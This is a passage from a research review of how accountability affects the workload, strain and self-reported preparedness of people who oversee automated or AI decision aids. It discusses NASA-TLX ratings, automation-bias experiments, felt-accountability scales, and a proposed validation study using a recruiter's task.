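Physiological measures include heart rate, the variation between heartbeats, and brain activity. Mansikka and Virtanen note that these allow continuous and objective monitoring, although they consider ratings equally sensitive for fighter pilots in simulators. Continuous measurement helps when the demands of a task change. Suppose a perfect scale would put a pilot's workload at 30 for nine minutes and 90 for one minute. Her average is 36 and her peak is 90, and nobody can tell which of these a single rating at the end reflects. But heart rate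 also responds to movement and anxiety, so an overseer who dreads an interview may have a faster pulse even though the task is no harder.

These measures can disagree with ratings even when all of them are working properly. A person can maintain her performance by trying harder, which raises her effort rating. She can also protect herself by dropping part of the job or accepting a lower standard, and her ratings may then stay moderate although the demands are high. Babaei and colleagues point out that failure can make a task feel more demanding, so poor performance may raise workload ratings as well as result from high workload.

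Monitoring is a particular problem because it can be exhausting even when it looks easy. Hart mentions research on people who watch for rare events, who may report a high workload because they are bored, even though they have very little to do. If we looked only at an overseer's response times and the number of actions she took, she would seem to be under almost no load.

Some researchers take such disagreements as evidence that workload is not a single quantity. If it were, a harder task should shift all the measures together, and several studies that Babaei and colleagues cite found that it does not. Researchers therefore need to decide before an experiment which measure answers their question. A well-chosen secondary task shows better than a questionnaire whether overseers have enough capacity left to deal with an emergency, but researchers who want to know whether overseers will put up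 with the job for years should ask them how it feels.

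## Whether accountability adds to an overseer's workload

If accountability works by making people check more, they will probably work harder, take longer or give less attention to their other tasks. A recruiter who reviews forty applications an hour and spends an extra 20 seconds on each needs about 13 more minutes for every hour of work. If she doesn't have them, she has to process fewer applications, neglect something else or hurry. An experiment that measures only one of these effects could easily miss the others.

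### Workload ratings in the hospital game

Wilkins predicted that players who expected an interview would give higher ratings on all six NASA-TLX scales. He expected them to think in more complex ways, feel more urgency and try harder, and to become frustrated as a result. He also expected them to feel more confident about their performance. His scales ran from 0 to 7 instead of 0 to 100, and the performance scale ran from poor to good, the reverse of the original. The table gives the averages, with confidence intervals calculated from his figures.

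| Scale (0 to 7) | Expected an interview | Told that nothing was recorded | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.85 | 3.75 | +0.10 | −0.9 to +1.1 |
| Physical demand | 1.35 | 1.95 | −0.60 | −1.8 to +0.6 |
| Temporal demand | 3.25 | 3.45 | −0.20 | −1.1 to +0.7 |
| Performance (high is good) | 5.35 | 5.80 | −0.45 | −1.3 to +0.4 |
| Effort | 3.10 | 3.40 | −0.30 | −1.3 to +0.7 |
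| Frustration | 1.80 | 1.45 | +0.35 | −0.6 to +1.3 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and four of the six went against the prediction.

Wilkins did not report an overall score, but readers can calculate a Raw TLX from the averages after subtracting the performance ratings from 7 to restore their original direction. This gives 2.50 for the accountable players and 2.53 for the others, or about 36 out of 100 for both. Without that subtraction, readers would get 3.12 and 3.30 and might conclude that accountability had made the game easier.

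### How large an increase could have gone unnoticed

With 20 players in each group, Wilkins had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in mental demand of about 1.35 points (0.9 standard deviations), equivalent to 19 points on a 100-point scale. He would have needed about 140 players in each group to have the same chance of detecting a half-point difference.

The confidence intervals are consistent with accountability raising mental demand by up to 1.1 points and effort by up to 0.7, or about 15 and 10 points on a scale of 100. In Hart and Staveland's simulation of supervisory control, ratings rose by 26 points between the easiest version and the hardest. Accountability therefore probably did not make the game feel drastically harder, but it could have added enough workload to matter to someone who worked like this all day. It could also have reduced workload by a similar amount.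 León and colleagues fairly describe the ratings when they say that the players reported similar levels of workload, but the ratings are weak evidence that the workloads were the same.

Wilkins suggests that accountable players may have reduced their workload by giving staff away, because they had fewer people to manage. This could have hidden an increase in workload from another source. But the reduction looks small. Players needed about six clicks to put a patient, a nurse and a doctor or surgeon in a room. Treating three fewer patients saved accountable players about 18 clicks out of nearly 500, and giving away staff required extra clicks. They may have had more idle moments while they waited for staff, but they still treated 96 per cent as many patients as the other group.

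The frustration ratings have a different problem. Players filled in the questionnaire after the game, when the accountable group still expected an interview. The frustration scale asks how insecure and stressed people felt, so some players may have been rating their nerves about the interview. An employer would want to know about those nerves too, but they are different from the game itself taking more work.

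### Slower decisions without higher ratings

The accountable players' slower decisions are better evidence that accountability made the task more demanding. The hospital game lasted 16 minutes regardless of what players did, so those who thought for longer could treat fewer patients instead of putting in more effort.

The delay may also have been too short for players to notice. Players who thought nothing was recorded treated a patient every 11.6 seconds on average, compared with every 12.1 seconds for accountable players. Even if slower decisions caused this entire gap, they added only half a second per patient. A player is unlikely to remember such a short delay when choosing a rating from 0 to 7.

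Players also had quiet periods, because the rush of patients moved between the two hospitals every four minutes. A player who did the extra thinking in quiet periods could take longer over decisions without feeling more pressed. Comparing decision times in busy and quiet periods would test whether this happened. If accountable players slowed down mainly when they had time to spare, the results might not apply to a recruiter who is busy all day.

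### What automation does to workload

Accountability usually adds demands to a job that automation has already changed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured that change in an experiment in which 56 engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, the students had to find its cause, order the right repair and keep the system stable during the one-minute repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

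One group of 14 students did everything by hand, and three other groups of 14 each had a different aid. The simplest aid diagnosed the fault. Another also listed the steps for dealing with it, and the most automated one carried out those steps once the student had approved them. The students worked for five 40-minute blocks, and the aids were available only in the middle three.

Workload, measured as the average of the six NASA-TLX ratings, fell in every group during the middle blocks. Practice probably explains the drop among students without an aid, but workload fell most for those with the most automated aid. When the aids were withdrawn, workload rose again, most of all in that group. In Skitka's flight task, students with and without an aid had reported equal effort. Manzey and colleagues could detect changes more easily because each student rated the work five times and could compare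 blocks.

These results suggest that an accountable overseer could have a higher workload than an unaccountable one but still a lower workload than someone working by hand. The extra load depends on how much checking people had stopped doing. The aided students still looked at 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Those with the most automated aid identified faults in 20.9 seconds on average, against about 28.4 seconds for the other aided groups, and were more likely to skip the most laborious checks. Spending another 7.5 seconds on each of the six faults in a block would have added 45 seconds of work in 40 minutes. A recruiter who had stopped reading files that take four minutes each would add much more work by starting to read them again.

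The number of checks can also be a poor guide to how carefully people work. Near the end of the fourth block, the aids gave one wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 aided students accepted it. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, but those who missed it did not. If accountability had made the students who missed it concentrate more, their mental workload might have risen without any increase in the number of checks.

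In a second experiment, 88 students used the most automated aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. Manzey and colleagues compared checking in the two groups that worked for four blocks. Students who had seen the aid fail looked at 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others, but did not take significantly longer to verify diagnoses. Among all 88 students, two of the 44 who had seen the early failure accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44.

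More thorough checking therefore does not have to take much more time, at least when people have seen for themselves that the aid can fail. It may still have taken more effort, but the researchers did not measure workload in the second experiment. They also did not vary accountability in either experiment, so the link to accountability is an inference.

### Felt accountability and strain at work

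A 16-minute game cannot show what years of accountability do to people. Organisational researchers usually ask employees about job tension or emotional exhaustion (feeling drained by work), which are forms of strain rather than workload. People can feel strain in a job with little to do, and a day of heavy workload need not cause it.

In their review, Hall and colleagues found that people who feel more accountable generally report more job tension. Some studies also linked accountability to exhaustion and depressed mood. Accountable employees were more satisfied with their jobs in some studies and less satisfied in others. Hall and colleagues suggest that people may need some accountability to motivate them, but that too much wears them out. An average across employees could hide this pattern, because it would combine those who have too little accountability with those who have too much.

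*Dancing in Shackles* (2022) reports a survey of 294 employees in China. They rated their felt accountability first, their work overload (which is close to workload) two weeks later and their exhaustion (a form of strain) two weeks after that. Felt accountability had a correlation of 0.44 with overload and 0.22 with exhaustion, so it accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in overload and 5 per cent in exhaustion. Employees who felt more accountable also rated their own performance slightly higher (a correlation of 0.15).

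The study proposes that accountability leads to overload, which leads to exhaustion. Its text gives this indirect effect as −0.220, which would mean that accountability reduced exhaustion through overload. A table gives it as +0.199, which must be correct because it equals the product of the effects at the two steps (0.547 × 0.363).

Even with the right sign, the association may not be causal. The survey measured overload only once, so employees may already have been overloaded before they rated their accountability. Senior staff may have both more work and more people to answer to. The accountability questionnaire also included the statement that many people's jobs depend on the employee's success or failure. Someone who agrees with this has an important job, and probably a busy one, whether or not anyone asks them to explain their work.

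For an employer, the conditions under which accountability causes strain matter more than the average correlation between the two. One study in the review by Hall and colleagues found that autonomy, the freedom to decide how to do one's work, removed the link between accountability and strain. Another found that accountability raised tension when combined with negative affectivity, a tendency to experience unpleasant emotions.

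The effects of feeling accountable also depend on how well the job suits the person. Lanivich, Brees and colleagues (2010, *P-E Fit as moderator of the accountability*) found in two samples that employees who felt highly accountable were more satisfied and less depressed when they fitted their work environment well.

Zellars, Hochwarter and colleagues (2011), in *Accountability for others, perceived resources, and well being*, studied two samples, of 201 and 182 people, who expected to answer for what others do. Among those who felt they had few resources, more accountability went with more tension and less satisfaction. Among those who felt they had plenty, tension was lowest at a middle level of accountability. These studies concerned other people's conduct, but an overseer is in a similar position because she answers for what a machine does.

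These findings give some support to the sceptics' view that accountability cannot replace time, information and authority. A recruiter who expects to be questioned about her decisions can prepare if she is free to take longer over a difficult file or refuse to use a ranking she distrusts, but if she has forty applications an hour and no power to slow down, she can only worry. However, the studies rely on surveys, and people who are coping badly may be more likely to say that they lack autonomy or resources.

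Researchers still treat the overall effect as an open question. *Accountability at Work* (2025), a study of healthcare professionals in the Netherlands, starts from uncertainty about whether accountability affects frontline professionals positively or negatively.

### Fatigue among people who oversee AI

Recent evidence suggests that overseeing AI can be tiring in itself. Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Of those who used AI, 14 per cent reported the mental fatigue called "brain fry". The workers most at risk used several AI tools or oversaw several AI agents.

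According to Fortune (2026), workers in the same survey reported 14 per cent more mental effort when their AI-related work needed a high level of oversight, such as reading and interpreting text that a language model had written. They also reported 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload.

The survey covered the jobs people already had, so it did not vary accountability. Employers may ask for close oversight mainly when mistakes are serious, which is also when someone is likely to demand an explanation. The extra fatigue could come from reading the AI's output, having to answer for it, or doing difficult work that would have been tiring without AI.

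These results seem to conflict with those of Manzey and colleagues, whose students found the work easier with an aid. This is probably because the students had a fixed number of faults to deal with, so the aid left them with less to do. At work, people can use the time saved to take on more. Julie Bedard, a partner at Boston Consulting Group who co-wrote the survey, told Fortune that people were getting much more done but felt they had too many decisions to make.

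If accountability adds work to each decision, the total added work should grow with the number of decisions. Suppose an employee needs one minute to make sure she could justify approving an agent's work. With 20 approvals a day, this takes 20 minutes. If her employer gives her more agents and she has 200 approvals a day, it takes three hours and 20 minutes. She would probably stop doing this for most approvals long before she reached 200 a day. Her workload ratings might then show little increase, even though she could no longer justify those approvals.

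Adding an interview to the life-support task would measure these effects more directly. After a first block with the aid, the researchers could tell half the students that they would have to justify their later decisions. The computer already records which readings students open and how long they spend on them, and the carbon dioxide task shows whether they are neglecting other duties. Asking each student to rate workload before and after the announcement would also make differences easier to detect. If each person's two ratings correlated at 0.8, detecting a five-point difference would require about 50 people in each group instead of 125.

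## Whether self-reported preparedness measures felt accountability

In Wilkins's hospital game, players who expected an interview shared more staff than the others, but they did not rate themselves as more prepared to justify their actions. Wilkins used that rating as his measure of accountability. Either expecting an interview changed how people played without making them feel more accountable, or the rating measures something other than felt accountability.

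### One question after the game

Soon after the game, Wilkins asked all 40 players to rate, on his seven-point scale, how prepared they were to justify their play to an interviewer. He predicted higher ratings from the players who expected an interview. He reasoned that players who felt ready to explain their decisions must have been mindful of them during the game, and that this mindfulness would show how accountable they had felt. Both inferences are open to doubt. On the second, a player could also be mindful because she enjoys the game.

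Their ratings were slightly lower, averaging 5.55 (SD 1.19), compared with 5.95 (SD 1.28) for the players who thought nobody was keeping a record. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31; 95 per cent confidence interval about −1.2 to +0.4). León and colleagues, whose paper appears to cover the same experiment, also report no difference.

The experiment's small size does not fully explain why the prediction failed. The interval runs from a fall of more than a point to a rise of 0.4 points, so if accountability does increase these ratings, the increase is probably small.

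The scale also left little room for an increase. Wilkins did not publish individual answers, but the comparison group's average and standard deviation would fit nine 7s, six 6s, one 5, three 4s and one 3. With those answers, if all 20 players had felt one point more prepared, the average would have risen by only 0.55 points, because the nine at 7 could not have chosen a higher number. This limit can hide part of an increase but cannot make it look like a fall.

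### Expectation, confidence and ability

A person who says she is prepared to justify her decisions may mean that she expects questions, that she is confident in her reasons, or that she could explain them well if asked. She may have one of these without the others. For example, a recruiter whom nobody has questioned for five years may feel sure that she could defend every choice, while a colleague whose manager questions her every Friday may feel badly prepared even though her notes would satisfy an auditor.

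Felt accountability depends on expecting to be questioned, which Wilkins's question barely measures. Players in the comparison group had no reason to expect an interviewer, so they had to imagine one to answer. A player could honestly choose "very prepared" while being certain that nobody would question them.

Accountability could also make a player expect questions more strongly while making her less confident in her reasons. Her rating might depend equally on the two. If the prospect of an interview raises her expectation by one point and lowers her confidence by one point, her rating stays the same, so the rating alone cannot show whether the announcement affected either. If her confidence instead falls by 1.8 points, her rating falls by 0.4 points, which is the difference Wilkins found.

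Wilkins offers two explanations for the lower ratings. Players who believed the hard drive had failed may have felt safer, because no record could contradict what they said. The pressure of accountability may also have made the other players less sure of themselves. If either explanation is right, the question measured the players' confidence instead of the felt accountability he wanted it to measure.

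### Why accountable people may rate themselves lower

Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002), in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, studied how having to defend a judgement of one's own work affects self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself too favourably. In four experiments, American students wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars or Saturn, then graded it on five qualities, such as clarity and persuasiveness. Before grading, some learned that they would have to explain, justify and defend their grades to another person, while others learned that their grades would be confidential.

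Accountable students gave themselves lower grades every time:

| Experiment | Students | Highest possible grade | Accountable | Not accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 9 | 6.31 | 6.82 |
| 2 | 82 | 11 | 7.71 | 9.43 |
| 3 | 150 | 11 | 7.21 | 8.27 |
| 4 | 115 | 11 | 7.09 | 7.79 |

The students wrote their essays before they heard about any conversation, so accountability cannot have made the essays worse. It changed only how they judged them. (Hall and colleagues summarise this research as finding higher self-scores among accountable people, but the published averages show the opposite.)

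The third experiment included another group of students, who had to justify their grades in writing but would remain anonymous. They gave themselves an average of 7.94, not significantly different from the students who had nothing to justify. The 7.21 in the table comes from students whom the reviewer could identify, so being identifiable seems to have made people more modest. In the fourth experiment, accountable students averaged 6.37 if they heard that the reviewer was very judgemental and 7.78 if they heard that the reviewer was not.

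Sedikides and colleagues think that people who expect an evaluation start looking for their own weaknesses. Their evidence for this step is weaker. Accountable students reported thinking about their weaknesses as writers only a little more than the others did, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The students may also have wanted to avoid seeming boastful in the coming conversation. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether students came to think less of their essays or only said they did.

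Wilkins's players were in a similar position to the identifiable students, because they expected to meet an expert in person. Accountability lowered self-grades by about 0.4 standard deviations in the first and fourth essay experiments, close to the 0.32 by which it lowered preparedness ratings in the hospital game. The comparison is only suggestive, because grading an essay is different from judging one's readiness for an interview, and the difference in preparedness ratings may be due to chance.

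The third experiment also shows how to measure the expectation itself. Students ticked a statement to show whether they expected to have to explain, justify and defend their grades. Of those who answered, 40 of 45 identifiable students expected to, compared with 28 of 49 anonymous ones and 16 of 44 who had nothing to justify. The identifiable students were the most likely to expect to justify their grades, and they graded themselves the least generously. A researcher with only their self-grades might have concluded that the announcement had backfired or failed.

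The same answers show why experimenters should ask participants whether they felt accountable. More than a third of the students in the unaccountable group still expected to explain themselves. If players in the hospital game's comparison group had similar doubts about the broken hard drive, the two groups differed less in felt accountability than Wilkins intended.

### Overestimating one's own explanations

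People may overestimate how well they can explain something. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because they discovered what they did not know when they tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil call the original overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

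This may have affected the hospital game. A player who expects an interview may rehearse her answers, discover that she cannot say why she kept two idle nurses, and lower her preparedness rating, even though she is now better prepared because she knows which question to worry about. A player who expects no interview has no reason to rehearse and may never notice the gap. Explaining one's own choices is different from explaining a zip, since people can remember what they did. But memory is unreliable, as it was for the pilots who "remembered" cues that their instruments had never shown.

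People who work with AI also misjudge their own performance. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use an AI system to answer 20 reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their scores by about four points. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similar problem among 16 experienced software developers. They believed afterwards that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them about 19 per cent slower. Newer tools may well save time, but that would not show that developers have become better at estimating how much.

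Neither experiment asked people to justify decisions, so applying the results to overseers is an inference, though a plausible one when the machine gives reasons for its recommendation. For example, a recruiter who has read a fluent explanation of why an applicant ranks first may feel ready to defend the choice, and realize only during the interview that she cannot say whether the explanation was true.

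### What researchers have shown about the question

So far, Wilkins's question has only face validity, which means that it looks like a measure of the right thing. Wilkins acknowledges relying on this. The question looks like a measure of accountability because it mentions justifying decisions to an interviewer, but on a closer reading it seems more like a measure of confidence.

Content validity is how fully a measure covers a concept. Wilkins's question leaves out much of what Hall and colleagues include in felt accountability, such as an evaluation and the rewards or sanctions that depend on it. Researchers often ask experts to judge coverage before using a questionnaire. In *Development of three scales to measure leader accountability*, for example, six experts reviewed the statements for relevance, but Wilkins describes no such review.

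A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Wilkins could not test his question for this because he had found no existing measure of accountability. Organisational researchers had one by then, but its statements are about people's jobs and their top management, so he would have had to rewrite them for a 16-minute game.

Discriminant validity requires that a measure of felt accountability not agree too closely with measures of something else, such as satisfaction with one's own work. The hospital game gives some reason to doubt that self-reported preparedness meets this requirement. Accountable players rated both their preparedness and their performance slightly lower than the other players rated theirs. Neither difference was significant, but both ratings may reflect how well players thought they had done. Wilkins could test this with his existing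 data by checking whether the players who rated their performance highly also felt most prepared.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure predicts something that it ought to predict. Preparedness ratings should most obviously predict how well people justify themselves when asked. Wilkins describes no interviews, so there are no scored explanations to compare with the ratings. He also does not report whether players who felt more prepared shared more staff. That check would be useful too, but with 20 players in a group, only a correlation of about 0.44 or more would be significant. The airline pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more, so a self-report can be related to behaviour, but their reports were of accountability rather than preparedness.

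A measure should also give consistent results. Researchers can estimate consistency by asking several questions about the same thing or by repeating a question later, but Wilkins did neither. He calls his study exploratory and says the field still needs a reliable measure of accountability.

### Longer scales of felt accountability

According to Hall and colleagues, organisational researchers most often measure felt accountability with eight statements that Hochwarter and colleagues published in 2007. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "I often have to explain why I do certain things at work". Other statements concern how closely colleagues scrutinise the person's efforts and how important those efforts are.

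The scale has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.73. Alpha summarises how closely people's answers to the different statements go together, and 1 is the maximum. It rises with the number of statements as well as with their agreement. If k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them, then for standardised answers

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With eight statements, an alpha of 0.73 implies an average correlation between them of only about 0.25, so people who strongly agree with one statement may agree only weakly with another.

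More seriously, Hall and colleagues think the scale mainly measures felt responsibility, because only one of its eight statements refers directly to explaining oneself. Two statements refer to top management, which most employees of large organisations rarely deal with.

A higher alpha would not solve this problem, because a set of statements can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. The three scales of leader accountability, which cover responsibility, openness and answerability, had alphas of 0.98 and 0.99 among 148 participants. Alphas that high can mean that people are answering nearly the same question repeatedly, and the developers later removed statements they considered redundant.

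Public administration researchers have tried to separate the parts of felt accountability. The instrument by Overman, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen covers whether people expect to answer for their decisions, whether they consider this legitimate, and whether they think the person judging them has enough expertise. The researchers developed it using two samples totalling 2,702 public employees, according to Accountable Governance's *Theoretical and conceptual work*. The published article, *A validated measurement for felt relational accountability in the public sector* (2020), reports that they cross-validated it, which means checking that results from one sample also hold in another.

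The statements for heads of public agencies include one that the ministry above them holds them accountable for all their decisions and another that it gives constructive feedback. The three parts had reliabilities between 0.65 and 0.76 in that group, which is adequate for comparing groups but rather low for judging one person.

Keeping the parts separate is useful because they correspond to some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for careful thinking. For example, a recruiter who fully expects questions from a manager who knows nothing about the software would score high on expectation and low on the manager's expertise. A single average would make her look moderately accountable.

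Han and Perry's (2020) employee accountability scale divides the concept differently, into whether others can trace an action to the employee, observe it, evaluate it, ask for an explanation and attach consequences to it. Yıkılmaz and Sürücü (2021), in *Çalışan Hesap Verebilirliği Ölçeğinin Türkçeye Uyarlanması*, adapted the scale into Turkish and tested its validity and reliability. A version for experiments would have suited the hospital game particularly well, because the two groups differed in whether anyone could observe their play and whether anyone would ask about it.

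*Individual Accountability in Organizations* (2018) presents another questionnaire, which divides accountability into three factors. Its developers report that this structure was consistent across several studies and that they found evidence of criterion validity. Overman and Ropes, in *Measuring micro-foundations of governance*, describe strong recent growth in validated questionnaires of this sort. Researchers who want to measure felt accountability can now build on existing questionnaires, although they would need to adapt statements about a permanent job to a short task and then validate them again.

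With all these scales, as with Wilkins's question, people may say what sounds good. Hall and colleagues note that most people say yes when asked whether they feel accountable, and that researchers cannot yet tell how many of them mean it. One alternative is to watch people at work. *The Emotional Backlash of Public Accountability* (Overman, Neo and Hall, 2026) combined 98 hours of observation with 12 interviews to study how police officers react emotionally to the prospect of answering for their actions. Observation can reveal reactions that a questionnaire leaves out, but it takes too long for an experiment with hundreds of people.

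### A study that could validate the question

A validation study could use the recruiter's task. Two hundred people would check a computer's ranking of job applicants, all knowing that the software records which pages they open. A random half would learn at the start that a researcher will interview them about their decisions. If ratings vary as much as they did in the hospital game, a study with 100 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference between the groups.

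Before the main study, the researchers would ask a few people to think aloud as they answer the preparedness question, to learn how they interpret it. They would also test more demanding labels for the top of the scale, such as "could defend every decision in detail", until most answers fell nearer the middle.

Right after the task, participants would rate how likely it is that someone will ask them to explain their decisions, how confident they are in their reasons, how well they did, and how prepared they are to justify themselves. They would also respond to a few statements adapted from a longer scale. The questions would appear in random order so that the same one didn't always influence the rest.

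A researcher would then interview all 200 people for ten minutes each, including those who had not expected it. This would take about 33 hours. Everyone would explain the same five decisions, two of which would concern applicants whom the software had ranked wrongly. Two scorers, who would not know anyone's group or ratings, would read the transcripts and give each explanation one point for each of the following:

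- It cites a fact from the applicant's file.
- The software's record shows that the person opened the page with that fact before deciding.
- The fact is relevant to the job.
- It deals with the strongest evidence against the decision.

Each participant would get a score out of 20, and the researchers would check how closely the two scorers agreed. Participants would then rate their preparedness again. A lower second rating would suggest that they had overestimated how well they could explain themselves.

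If preparedness measures felt accountability, it should be higher in the group that expected an interview, and it should correlate more strongly with the expectation of being questioned than with confidence. If it correlates more strongly with confidence, researchers should call it confidence. If it predicts the interview scores, it could be a useful measure of people's ability to justify themselves, even if it does not measure accountability. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.42, which is precise enough to distinguish a moderate correlation from none.

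The group that expected an interview might also rate itself as less prepared but then give better explanations. A researcher who collected only the ratings would conclude that accountability had not helped these people, even though it had made them better at justifying their decisions and more aware of what they could not justify.
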